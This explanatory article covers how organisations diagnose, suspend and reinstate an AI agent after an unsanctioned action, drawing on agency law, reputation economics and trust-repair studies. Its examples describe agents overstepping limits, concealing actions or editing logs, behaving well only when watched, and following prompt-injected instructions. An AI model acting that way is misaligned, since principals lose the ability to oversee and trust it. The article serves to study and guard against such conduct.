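# Restoring trust in an AI agent after an unsanctioned action: whether, when and on what terms

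## What trust, suspension and reinstatement mean here

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can run code, send messages, spend money or publish a web page. People delegate to agents, as they do to each other, to save time or to get work done that they cannot do themselves. Sometimes an agent does something that nobody authorised, and whoever delegated the work must then decide whether to use it again, how soon, with what permissions and under what checks. Some AI developers made that decision publicly about their own systems in 2026. The problem is much older than AI, and most of the concepts for thinking about it come from economics and from the law on people who act for others.

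Suppose a software company uses a coding agent to test its product every night and write up the results. The company has told the agent to post the results only on the internal site. One morning an engineer finds that the agent has published some of them on a public website. No customer has complained, no competitor seems to have noticed, and the rest of the night's work was good.

### Authority, and acting outside it

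The company is the *principal*, the person or organisation that delegates work and can widen, narrow or withdraw the permission to do it. The coding system is the *agent*, which acts on the principal's behalf. The developer that trained the underlying model may be a third party, in which case the company can take permissions away from the agent but usually cannot retrain it.

Publishing the results was an *unsanctioned action*, meaning an action outside what the principal authorised, whatever its cause or result. It was unsanctioned whether the agent misread a settings file or followed an instruction that an attacker had planted in a document, and it would still have been unsanctioned if the public post had brought in ten new customers.

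The limits of an agent's authority are usually less clear than this, because no instruction covers everything. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The agent has to decide which platform to use, which transactions to enter and how to market the goods. Agency law, the common-law rules on one person acting for another, has long dealt with such gaps. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of those rules, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wishes it to act as it does.

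The same expense can fall within or outside an agent's authority, depending on its instructions. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, but doesn't say how. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when other services cost $100 and $75. That was probably within the assistant's authority, since the matter was urgent and the manager had set no limit. In *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai), the manager sets a $100 limit, so an agent who spends $150 exceeds its authority and, if it is a human agent, owes the $50 difference.

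If the coding agent had put wrong figures on the internal site, it would have made a mistake within its authority. If the company had said only "post the results where the whole team can see them", a public site would have been a poor choice but arguably a permitted one, and the company would need to fix its instruction. A principal who overlooks this distinction will suspend agents when its own vague instructions are at fault.

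The legal test needs some adapting because it depends on what the agent believed, and Kolt points out that nobody yet has a reliable way to establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. Desai and Riedl also put the test in a form that avoids this difficulty: would a reasonable person, in the same situation and with the same knowledge, have taken this action? The principal can still get the facts wrong. If an engineer had moved the results to the public site by hand and forgotten about it, blaming the agent would be a *false alarm*, a finding of misconduct when the agent did nothing that should count against it.

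### Trust as a choice about checking

*Trust* here means how much the principal lets the agent do without checking it. Suppose the coding agent writes forty reports a week, and an engineer used to read four of them before they went out. After the incident, she reads all forty. Trust has dropped from thirty-six unchecked reports a week to none, regardless of how she feels about the agent.

How someone feels about a tool often doesn't match how much they rely on it. The engineer may like the tool and still read every line, or thoroughly distrust it and let it run because the release is on Friday and nobody has time to look. A questionnaire would measure the feeling, and a log of what she checked would measure the reliance. Reliance is what the principal actually decides, and it can vary by degree and by task, so the company can leave the nightly tests unchecked while taking away the right to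 publish. Focusing on reliance also avoids the question of whether software can deserve resentment. The feeling still matters because it can affect reliance. An angry manager, for example, may keep checking long after the reasons for checking have gone.

Checking also takes time. Kolt observes of agents in general that a principal who tightens control too far loses the benefit of delegating. If the engineer spends as long checking the forty reports as she would have spent writing them, the company has no use for the agent, however safe it has become.

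### Deterring the agent and finding out what it is

Economists distinguish two problems that a principal can have with an agent, and both arise because the agent has information that the principal lacks.

*Moral hazard* concerns what the agent does once it has the job. The company cannot watch everything, so an agent may gain by departing from instructions. The gain could be money, a task finished sooner, or a higher score in whatever process trains the agent. The classic remedy is to attach a consequence to the departure, most naturally the loss of future work.

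This remedy depends on repeated dealings. Suppose a human contractor gets a benefit of 10 from the company every week and could get a one-off 30 by breaking a rule. The value of future weeks today depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of benefit received one period later. With a factor of 0.9, next week's 10 is worth 9 today, the week after's is worth 8.1, and all the future weeks add up to 90. That is more than the 30 gained by breaking the rule, so the threat of dismissal works. With a factor of 0.5, the future weeks add up to only 10, and the threat fails. The factor can also represent the chance that there will be a next week, which matters for an AI agent that the company may replace with a newer version. In the simplest models, a known end date makes the threat fail on the last job, therefore also on the one before it, and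 so on back to the first.

*Hidden type* is a lasting trait of the agent that the principal can only infer. Three types matter here: a sound agent, a careless one, and a *deceptive* one, which behaves well when it expects to be observed and pursues other aims when it does not. Kolt gives the example of a job candidate, who knows more about their own competence than the employer does. This makes it hard to choose well before hiring, a difficulty economists call adverse selection. After hiring, everything the agent does is evidence about its type, and probability theory gives a rule for how much a single act should change the principal's opinion.

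The two problems can call for opposite responses to the same public post. If the company faces pure moral hazard, it has learned nothing new about the agent from the post, because any agent with the same incentives and the same gap in supervision would have done the same. The company should then enforce the announced suspension in full and restore the old permissions. Cutting it short because the project is late would show that the threat was empty. If the company faces a hidden type, the length of the suspension has no value in itself, since a careless agent is still careless after a month idle. The suspension helps only if the company learns something about the agent in the meantime. After a day of reading the logs, the company might clear the agent completely, or might find an edited record that hid the post, and then it could reasonably drop the agent for good even though the leak did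 no harm.

The remedies also interfere with each other. A strong enough threat makes even a deceptive agent behave well, at least where it expects someone to look, so good conduct under threat is weaker evidence of the agent's type.

How far the moral-hazard account applies to software is disputed. Kolt doubts that rewards and penalties will work on AI agents as they do on people, because agents do not by default value money or freedom and often fail through lack of competence, not lack of motivation. Building in self-interest to make penalties effective might make things worse, since an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Desai and Riedl likewise hold that software does not register penalties as a rational person does, and they warn against reading the negative scores used in training as a kind of pain. But Kolt also cites growing research on AI systems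 that pursue aims of their own, and an argument by the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that companies producing AI may be highly sensitive to their reputations. A suspension could therefore deter through the developer, which could lose a customer and can retrain the model. Hidden type looks like the safer starting point for an AI agent, with deterrence added where there is evidence that someone, or the agent itself, responds to it.

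### What agency law adds

A principal can generally revoke an agent's authority at will. Desai and Riedl trace this to consent, since both sides agreed to the relationship and the principal therefore keeps the power to end it. The California Supreme Court has restated the rule that a principal may revoke at any time before the agent finishes the job, unless the agency is "coupled with an interest", meaning that the agent has its own stake in the subject matter, like a lender who may sell the borrower's property if the loan goes unpaid. A principal who revokes may still owe damages for the lost benefits of the agency. An AI agent has no commission to lose, so any such claim would presumably come from its vendor, under the contract.

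Revoking an agent's authority does not automatically take effect against outsiders. Under a California statute reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, a good-faith transaction with the agent still binds the principal if the other party did not actually know of the revocation. A District of Columbia statute on powers of attorney, published by the D.C. Council, gives similar protection to the agent as long as it has not learned that its authority has ended. An outsider can have a claim even if the agent never had authority. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, the outsider must prove that the principal's own words or conduct, not just the agent's, led it to believe the agent was acting for the principal, and that it reasonably relied on that belief and was harmed as a result.

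To suspend the agent, the software company therefore has to do more than tell it to stop. The company also has to tell the web host and anyone else who deals with the agent, and cancel the agent's passwords and access keys. The suspension should also cover any helper agents, because Kolt notes that AI agents can create others to do parts of a task.

Opinions differ on how easy it is to stop an agent. Desai and Riedl are not very worried, since an agent has to go through other companies' software interfaces and cannot complete a purchase unless the seller's system accepts it. Kolt expects trouble where stopping the agent would be costly or where the agent can resist. The coding agent is an easy case because it has only one key to one website, but an agent with broad access to the company's own servers would be harder to stop.

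All of this borrows from agency law, which may not apply to AI. An AI system is not a legal person, and the Restatement requires an agent to be a person. Kolt quotes its comment that "at present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and reads "at present" as leaving room for change. Some scholars would already treat AI systems as agents, arguing that agency law has always covered agents who use their own judgement and depart from instructions. Others reply that an agency relationship needs consent, which software cannot give.

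The stronger objection to treating an AI as a legal agent concerns liability. A principal is generally not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so a company whose AI was a legal agent could disown the actions that go most badly wrong. Desai and Riedl describe a similar attempt by Air Canada. After its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument. Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law should guide the governance of AI only by analogy, and Kolt uses it in much the same way. Here, *principal* and *agent* therefore describe who delegates and who acts, and calling an action unsanctioned does not free the company from responsibility for it.

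### The order of decisions

The principal's decisions depend on one another, and they fall into a rough order.

1. **Diagnose.** The company finds out what happened, whether the action really lay outside the agent's authority, and what it shows about the agent. In practice it would block the agent's access to the public site within the hour, as a precaution, and investigate while the block holds.
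2. **Suspend.** A *suspension* withdraws permissions for a limited time or until someone meets stated conditions. It can be narrow: the coding agent might lose the right to post anything and go on running tests.
3. **Decide whether to continue at all.** *Permanent forfeiture* is a decision never to rely on this agent again, whatever it does later. The choice comes before repair because there is no sense in paying to mend an agent that the company will not take back.
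4. **Repair.** The company, or the developer if the fault lies in the model, changes whatever produced the action. That may turn out to be the company's own instructions.
5. **Readmit on probation.** *Reinstatement* is the return of some or all of the withdrawn permissions. *Probation* is the period that follows, with narrower permissions, closer checks and stated rules for promotion or renewed suspension. The coding agent might draft its posts for a month while an engineer presses the button.
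6. **Check.** As probation goes on, the company decides how often to look and at what. A check that the agent can see coming reveals little about a deceptive one, and a check that finds another unsanctioned action sends the company back to diagnosis.

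## Finding out what the unsanctioned action shows about the agent

The software company has blocked its coding agent from the public website, and an engineer now has the night's logs, the agent's instructions and the agent's own account of what happened. She needs to find the cause first, because a good agent with a wrong settings file could have made the same public post as an agent that the company should never use again.

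### Five causes and how to tell them apart

The instructions may have conflicted. For example, the agent may have been instructed in a file from March to keep results internal, and in a newer one to share them with outside testers, who can only read the public site. Or the agent may have lost an instruction, because a language model works from a limited amount of text at a time, and in a long session the software around it may shorten or drop the older parts. The engineer can check whether the rule was in the exact text the model received just before it posted, since the agent could not have followed a rule that was missing.

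The files, tools or websites the agent works with may have been faulty. Perhaps a settings file listed the public site's address under the name "internal". An agent can then break a rule while sincerely trying to keep it. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) includes this possibility in a model of promise-keeping. The honest party in the model keeps its promises whenever it can, but some turn out to be impossible to keep, and outsiders see only whether a promise was kept. The paper's business example is Lincoln Electric, which promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers. Losses in newly bought foreign operations then wiped out the surplus. A worker who saw only the missing bonus could not tell whether the company was unable or unwilling to pay. The software company is better placed, since it can inspect the settings file and the server records to find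 out what was possible that night.

Someone may have tampered with the agent's input. An attacker can plant a sentence such as "post all results publicly" in a document the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. The signs are text that nobody at the company wrote and a change in the agent's behaviour right after reading it. The attacker is to blame, but the incident still shows a weakness in the agent, because a better one would have treated the sentence as part of the document and not as an order.

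Excessive persistence leaves different evidence. The upload to the internal site fails, the agent tries again four times, and then it puts the results in the only other place where the team could read them. The action serves the company's goal but breaks its rule, and the agent may well report it as a success. The engineer can rerun the task with the upload still failing and tell the agent plainly to stop if it fails. If the agent still finds a way round, its fault is more serious than poor judgement about a vague instruction.

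Deliberate deception is the hardest cause to establish. The engineer would look for actions that do nothing for the task, false reports, deleted log entries, and behavior that changes depending on whether the agent expects to be observed. To detect that change, she would have to compare runs in which the agent has reason to think someone is watching with runs in which it does not.

Causes can also combine. A failed upload can lead an agent to keep trying until it finds a workaround, and if its training rewarded tidy reports, it may then leave the workaround out of its summary.

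Unlike an employer investigating a person, the company can run most of these tests by restoring the files as they stood that evening, starting a fresh copy of the agent from the same point and changing one thing at a time. Suppose fresh copies publish the results in 40 of 200 reruns with the original settings file, and in none of 200 after the engineer corrects one line of it. She has then found at least part of the cause. It also seems that 160 of the copies with the original file noticed the wrong address and 40 missed it, because nearly all of them would have published if the error had been impossible to notice.

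Reruns prove less when the action is rare. If the agent publishes in one run out of 1,000, there is an 82% chance that it won't publish in any of 200 reruns. A deceptive agent may also recognise a rerun as a test and behave.

### Why noise changes the verdict

The logs may fit more than one explanation, and the engineer then has to judge how likely each one is. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a principal takes advice from someone whose motives are unclear.

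Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considered a principal who can judge an adviser's reliability only from its actions. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, explains that the adviser is either a "friend" or an "enemy", the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, and the principal can verify the information at the end of each round. The friend always tells the truth. The enemy wants the opposite of what the principal wants, but sometimes tells the truth to earn trust it can use later. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, write that in politics, too, an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend to widen its future opportunities, and the partnership lasts until someone takes advantage of it.

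Suppose the principal thinks the adviser is 90% likely to be a friend, who never lies, and 10% likely to be an enemy, who lies in 40% of rounds. If the adviser lies, the new probability that it is a friend is the chance of "friend, and lied" divided by the total chance of a lie, which is (0.9 × 0) / (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0. The result would be the same if the principal had started at 99.9%. A single lie ends the adviser's credibility completely because only an enemy would have told it.

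*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends this model to advisers whose own information is imperfect, such as insiders and market gurus whose announcements move prices. Even an honest guru is then sometimes wrong. If that happens 10% of the time, a dishonest guru misleads people 40% of the time, and the initial probability of honesty is 90%, one bad forecast lowers that probability to (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4), or 69%. A second lowers it to 36% and a third to 12%. Further bad forecasts keep lowering it, but it never reaches zero.

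Noise replaces the zero in the first sum with a positive number, so one mistake doesn't ruin an honest adviser. It also protects dishonest advisers. Benabou and Laroque found that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out", since each deception could have been an error.

The noisy version fits an AI agent because even a sound one will sometimes misread a file. A public post alone therefore cannot show whether the agent is sound. Sobel's harsher rule applies only to an act that no sound agent would ever commit, and there may be very few of those.

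How much a bad act counts against an agent therefore depends on how often the best agents commit it. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, models advisers who all gain from lying and differ only in how averse they are to it. Pei constructs equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour) in which even the type most averse to lying lies now and then. A lie then does less damage to a reputation, and the worse types can rebuild theirs after exploiting it. They lie with certainty only when the listener is almost sure that they are the best type. So a high reputation is no reason to cut an investigation short, at least where the agent could be behaving well to gain trust. The model allows this pattern but does not predict that advisers will follow it.

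The direction of an error also matters. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a biased adviser who always wants the principal to lean the same way. When the adviser recommends leaning that way, its reputation falls even if the recommendation proves correct, though how far it falls can depend on the outcome. If the coding agent had published only the results that made its own work look good, the engineer should count that more heavily against it than an indiscriminate post that served nobody.

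### Working out the probabilities

Suppose that before the incident the company thought the coding agent was 90% likely to be sound, 9% likely to be careless and 1% likely to be deceptive. Suppose also that a sound agent commits an unsanctioned action in 0.1% of tasks, a careless one in 5% and a deceptive one in 2%. The deceptive agent has a lower rate than the careless one because it behaves well whenever it expects someone to look. These figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

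As before, each type's new probability is its starting probability times the chance that an agent of that type would do what this one did, divided by the total for all types so that the results add up to 100%. If the agent also hid the action, the product for each type includes the chance that the type would hide it, here 1%, 2% and 80%.

| | Sound | Careless | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 90% | 9% | 1% |
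| Chance of an unsanctioned action in one task | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| The two multiplied | 0.09% | 0.45% | 0.02% |
| **After one unsanctioned action** | **16%** | **80%** | **4%** |
| Chance of hiding it | 1% | 2% | 80% |
| All three multiplied | 0.0009% | 0.009% | 0.016% |
| **After a hidden unsanctioned action** | **3%** | **35%** | **62%** |

The action alone makes it unlikely that the agent is sound, but nearly all of the probability shifts to carelessness, and the probability of deception rises only from 1% to 4%. The action is weak evidence of deception over carelessness because careless agents do such things more often. Once the engineer finds that the agent hid the post, deception becomes by far the most likely explanation, because a deceptive agent is forty times as likely as a careless one to hide it.

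The action itself lowered the probability that the agent was sound from 90% to 16%, and hiding it lowered that further to 3%. Concealment matters more for telling whether the agent is careless or deceptive, which determines how a company should treat it. A careless agent can be put to work under closer checks, but a deceptive one will look for the gaps between them. If the agent had reported the post openly, the probability of deception would have been about 0.7%, slightly lower than before the incident.

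The result depends heavily on what counts as hiding. A sound agent would hardly ever edit a log to remove an entry, but it might leave the post out of a half-page summary. Suppose a sound agent would leave it out 30% of the time, a careless one 40% and a deceptive one 90%. The probabilities are then 12% sound, 80% careless and 8% deceptive, close to the result for the action alone. The result is most sensitive to the assumption about careless agents. If training had rewarded reports that look successful, so that careless agents hid their mistakes 20% of the time instead of 2%, a hidden action would give 84% careless and only 15% deceptive. The engineer should therefore find out how often ordinary agents of this kind cover up ordinary mistakes before she draws conclusions from a cover-up.

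The answer also depends on the starting probabilities, which the next table varies while keeping the other assumptions unchanged. Each cell gives the figures for sound, careless and deceptive, in that order. Some do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Before the incident | After the action | After a hidden action |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 9 / 1% | 16 / 80 / 4% | 3 / 35 / 62% |
| 90.9 / 9 / 0.1% | 17 / 83 / 0.4% | 8 / 78 / 14% |
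| 86 / 9 / 5% | 14 / 71 / 16% | 1 / 10 / 89% |
| 98 / 1 / 1% | 58 / 30 / 12% | 5 / 6 / 89% |

Two engineers who agree on every fact in the log could reasonably disagree about whether to keep the agent. One who starts by thinking that one agent in a thousand is deceptive will still think carelessness more likely after a cover-up, while one who starts at five in a hundred will be nearly sure of deception. They would do better to argue about the starting figure and its source than about the incident. The developer's tests and the agent's clean record could both inform that figure.

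The calculation also assumes that the action took place. Suppose the company relies on an automatic monitor that catches every unsanctioned action but also raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the tasks in which nothing went wrong. With the original starting figures, the agent is 51% likely to be sound after one alarm, and nearly half of such alarms are false. Checking that the post came from the agent, and not from a colleague who moved a file by hand, matters more than refining any of the other numbers.

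### How far to believe the agent's own account

The engineer can ask the agent why it published the results. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the company may have kept that text. Both are evidence of why the agent acted, but either may be unreliable.

Kolt's warning about the difficulty of establishing what an AI agent "knows" applies both to explanations a model writes after acting and to reasoning it writes beforehand. A later explanation is new text that the same system produces in reply to a question, and it may be a plausible story about the action instead of a record of what led to it. Earlier reasoning has the advantage of preceding the action, but it can still leave out whatever decided it.

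The engineer can use the agent's account without first deciding whether it is sincere. In one tradition Valsecchi surveys, a decision-maker treats an expert's opinion as data, like the result of an experiment, and asks how strongly it depends on the truth. If the agent would offer the same excuse whether or not it was true, the excuse carries no information about what happened.

Morris's model offers a way to calculate this. In its final round, where the adviser no longer has a reputation to protect, a good adviser reports what it has seen and a biased one always gives the same answer. To apply this to the post, suppose the engineer starts with two equally likely explanations, a wrong settings file or a misreading by the agent. A sincere agent, sound or careless, identifies the right one 80% of the time, while a deceptive agent always blames the file. If the agent admits to a misreading,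 she should be 80% confident that this is the explanation, since only a sincere agent would have given that answer. If it blames the file, how much she should believe it depends on its reputation. After an openly visible action, when the probability of deception is 4%, the excuse raises the probability of a faulty file from 50% to 78%. After a hidden action, when the probability of deception is 62%, the excuse raises it only to 57%.

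An admission is somewhat weaker evidence when the agent has a future to protect, because a deceptive agent might confess to a small mistake to draw attention away from a larger one. Morris found that concern for reputation can also distort what good advisers say. When they care enough about being believed later, they avoid true statements that would make them look biased, and in the extreme case the principal learns nothing from any adviser. Listening to reports and judging advisers by them also has benefits, since it restrains biased advisers and helps the principal tell good ones from bad, and any of these effects can dominate. But if a principal punishes every embarrassing report, agents may start leaving embarrassing facts out.

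This could happen to visible reasoning too, if a developer trains a model to avoid reasoning that looks bad. The reasoning may then look cleaner without the agent behaving any better. It is safer to treat incriminating reasoning as much stronger evidence of deception than innocent reasoning is against it. Suppose that, in the case of the hidden post, a deceptive agent would write innocent-looking reasoning 90% of the time and any other agent 99% of the time. Finding innocent reasoning would lower the engineer's estimate of the probability of deception only from 62% to about 60%, while finding a written plan to hide the post would raise it to about 94%.

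The most useful explanation is one she can check without trusting the agent. For example, "The settings file gives the wrong address on line 12" takes a minute to confirm. A change of story doesn't necessarily count against the agent. Valsecchi describes a model by the economist Li in which an adviser can show ability by contradicting an earlier report, provided that able advisers gain more than others from a second look. An agent may likewise correct its account because it learned something from the server log.

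Asking another copy of the same agent for a second opinion helps less. Valsecchi cites a result by Krishna and Morgan that a principal always gains something from consulting two advisers as long as their biases point in opposite directions. Two copies of one model presumably share their biases, so a person, or a model from a different developer, would be a better second reader of the logs.

### What the finding attaches to

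The company's finding about "the agent" could apply to one session, the tools and prompts around the model, the model's *weights* (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds), the training process that produced those weights, or the developer.

If one accountant takes money, the company learns something about that accountant and rather little about the person at the next desk. Copies of an AI agent, however, share the same weights. If the company runs 200 copies of the coding agent and the fault lies in the weights, the 62% applies to all 200, and suspending the one that posted the results leaves 199 others with the same trait. Good test results on one copy are likewise informative about the rest.

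A larger fleet also produces more incidents. If the copies together do 1,000 tasks a day, a sound model that goes wrong in 0.1% of tasks will produce about one unsanctioned action a day, and a careless one about fifty. The three-type calculation was for a single task, so an engineer who applies it to the one bad result and ignores the other 999 will wrongly condemn a sound model.

Copies of an agent that share weights can still act differently, because each works from its own instructions, documents and conversation. A copy that has read a planted instruction may act in a way that no other copy would. In that case the finding applies to that session and any other that read the same document. If the company gives every copy the same ambiguous instruction, the finding is about the instruction, and changing the model would waste money.

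An engineer can locate the fault by swapping one part of the system at a time. She first reruns the task with the same model in a fresh conversation. If the problem disappears, something in the original session caused it. If it persists, she runs another developer's model with the same tools and prompts. If that model also publishes the results, the tools and prompts are the most likely causes. If only the original model does, its weights probably contribute. If an earlier version of the original model passes the same test, that suggests something in the later training is responsible.

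The company usually cannot investigate further by itself, because it cannot see how the developer trained the model. The developer can compare versions from different stages of training and look for the point where the behaviour appeared. If a faulty training method caused it, other models the developer trained in the same way become suspect, even if they have never done anything wrong. The company may also have to judge the developer. If the developer had already seen the behaviour in its own tests and did not tell customers, they have reason to doubt its assurances about every model it sells.

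## How reliance falls after a failure and how it recovers

The software company's engineer now has a diagnosis and some rough probabilities, which should determine how much of the agent's work she keeps reading. But people also respond to other things, such as an apology, a good excuse or the order in which the failures came. Researchers have measured these responses among people, in people working with robots and, in 2026, among AI agents. They often scripted the partner's behavior in advance, so they knew how reliable it was and could see whether reliance changed to match.

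### People relying on people

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, asked 262 people to play a trust game for money. In each of seven rounds, a player got $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner chose how much to send back. The partner was really a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Players saw the partner's choice even in rounds when they had kept their money.

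Before the two bad rounds, half the players also received handwritten notes falsely promising to return $12. Before round three, the partner sent some players a promise to return $9 every time from then on, some an apology, some both and some nothing.

Good conduct led most players to pass their money again if nobody had lied to them, but lies slowed this recovery. Among players who received no message before round three, those who had heard the lies passed their money in that round about as often as those who had not. They then passed it less often, by 15 percentage points in round four, 30 in round five and 36 in round six.

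Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust "never fully recovers" after deception. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the delay, because it comes from extending a fitted curve past the end of a short game. The curve gives an eventual passing rate of about 89% without the lies and 52% with them, a gap of 37 points with a standard error of 17.

A promise raised passing by 58 points in round three but by only 7 in round six, by which time players who had received no promise had seen enough good rounds to catch up. After the lies, a promise raised passing by about 7 points even in round three. An apology without a promise raised it by 6, which may be due to chance. When the experimenters announced the last round, passing fell, although the partner had just returned $9 four times in a row. Players presumably expected the partner to take the money once it had no future rounds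 to lose, as the moral-hazard account predicts.

A lying partner would also have made more money at first, about $39 over the first six rounds compared with about $37 for a partner who sent no notes. In later rounds, the lost reliance would have cost the liar more than the lies had brought in.

The kind of fault also matters. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter confronted the applicant with a report that she had understated a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules, a failure of competence, and others that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. In a second experiment, 444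 students also read a memo reporting that the state accountancy board had found her guilty or cleared her. The table gives the students' average willingness to hire her, from 1 to 7.

| Accusation and finding | She apologised | She denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules, nothing proved | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose, nothing proved | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Did not know the rules, found guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
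| Did it on purpose, found guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Did not know the rules, cleared | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Did it on purpose, cleared | 4.38 | 5.67 |

While the facts were unknown, an apology worked slightly better than a denial for ignorance, and a denial worked clearly better for dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from one act. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. But most people believe that an honest person never cheats, so they take one admitted deception as proof of dishonesty. Sobel's model of friends and enemies rests on the same belief.

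Once the board had ruled, students were much less willing to hire an applicant whose denial had turned out to be false. The effect on their view of her character depended on the accusation. If she was accused of not knowing the rules, her average integrity rating was 2.62 after a false denial and 4.60 after an apology. If she was accused of misfiling on purpose, the ratings were similar, at 2.72 after a false denial and 2.63 after an apology. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) reports the finding in its title for a company accused of corruption.

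Even after the board cleared her, an innocent applicant who had apologised for cheating was rated 3.39 for integrity, against 5.30 for one who had denied it. AI agents that apologise whenever a user complains may have the same problem. If a colleague had moved the software company's test results to the public site by hand but the agent had apologised for it, the engineer might still distrust the agent after learning the truth.

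The two studies tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about apologies. Kim's applicant apologised and said the mistake would not happen again, while Schweitzer and colleagues tested the apology and the promise separately and found that only the promise helped. Schweitzer's players had also lost money to the partner, whereas Kim's students were judging a stranger on film.

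### People relying on robots

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan had 240 people work with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised for them, denied them, explained them or promised to be trustworthy. According to the World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, none of the four responses fully repaired the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes.

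Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Robots Say No* that the robot in that experiment may have made its next mistake before trust had time to recover. They tested a single disappointment and kept measuring afterwards. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot did not come when the player called for help. Half the players saw only "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone out of the building first. In both groups, the robot came 30 seconds later and the rest of the game was identical.

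Players' self-reported trust in the robot fell after the failure from 8.11 out of 10 to 4.26 among those who got no explanation, and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who got one. The explanation therefore reduced the drop only slightly. But by the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.89 with the explanation and only 6.21 without it.

These ratings measure feelings, and the game forced players to use the robot for some of the fires, so it could not show how much they would have chosen to rely on it. Scores on a longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, fell almost as much for players who got the explanation (5.8 points) as for the rest (6.4). The explanation was also true, since the robot did have a good reason to refuse, and players were right to think better of it.

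*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring reliance. It analysed the choices of 16 people who each handled 60 medicine deliveries in a simulated hospital. For each delivery, a person could send a robot on its own or steer it by hand. Robots on their own succeeded 75% of the time, regardless of what anyone said or did. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

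The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each person is in either a high-trust or low-trust state and can switch after each delivery. People in the high state sent the robot on every simple delivery and 91% of complicated ones, while people in the low state sent it about half the time. The table gives the estimated chance that a person was in the high state after each kind of event, depending on their starting state.

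| Event | Starting from high trust | Starting from low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |
| Robot failed and denied fault | 88% | 0% |
| Robot failed, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Robot failed, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Robot failed, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Person steered by hand | 14% | 0% |

Denial was the best message for preserving high trust, but it did not help when trust was low. A long explanation was the most useful message then, though one successful delivery raised trust twice as much. The ranking of the messages is uncertain because there were few failures. Even if everyone had sent the robot every time, 960 deliveries would have produced only about 240 failures, or about 60 for each message. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that hide a real fault, even if they work well.

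### AI agents relying on each other

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by what an agent will give up to check a teammate, so there is no need to ask the agent how it feels. Four agents have to escape from a room by giving a four-part password, and each holds the arithmetic puzzle for one part. For the other parts, an agent sees which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

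In each round an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random, so waiting indefinitely is also dangerous. Agents that escape score their remaining coins.

Three of the agents were copies of the model Chen was testing. The fourth, called D, was a script that made errors on a schedule. The others never saw errors directly and had to infer them when endorsements conflicted or a volunteer died.

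Some models check a lot whoever their partner is, so the raw number of checks is a poor measure of trust. Chen therefore also ran a memoryless version of each model, which reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. The measure of trust is how much less a model checks when it can remember that D has been reliable. The first three columns of figures below give the average number of checks per game, excluding games in which D was wrong.

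| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
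| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

The four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85% when D was always right. GPT-5.4 mini cut it by about 40%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's reduction was small enough that it could be chance.

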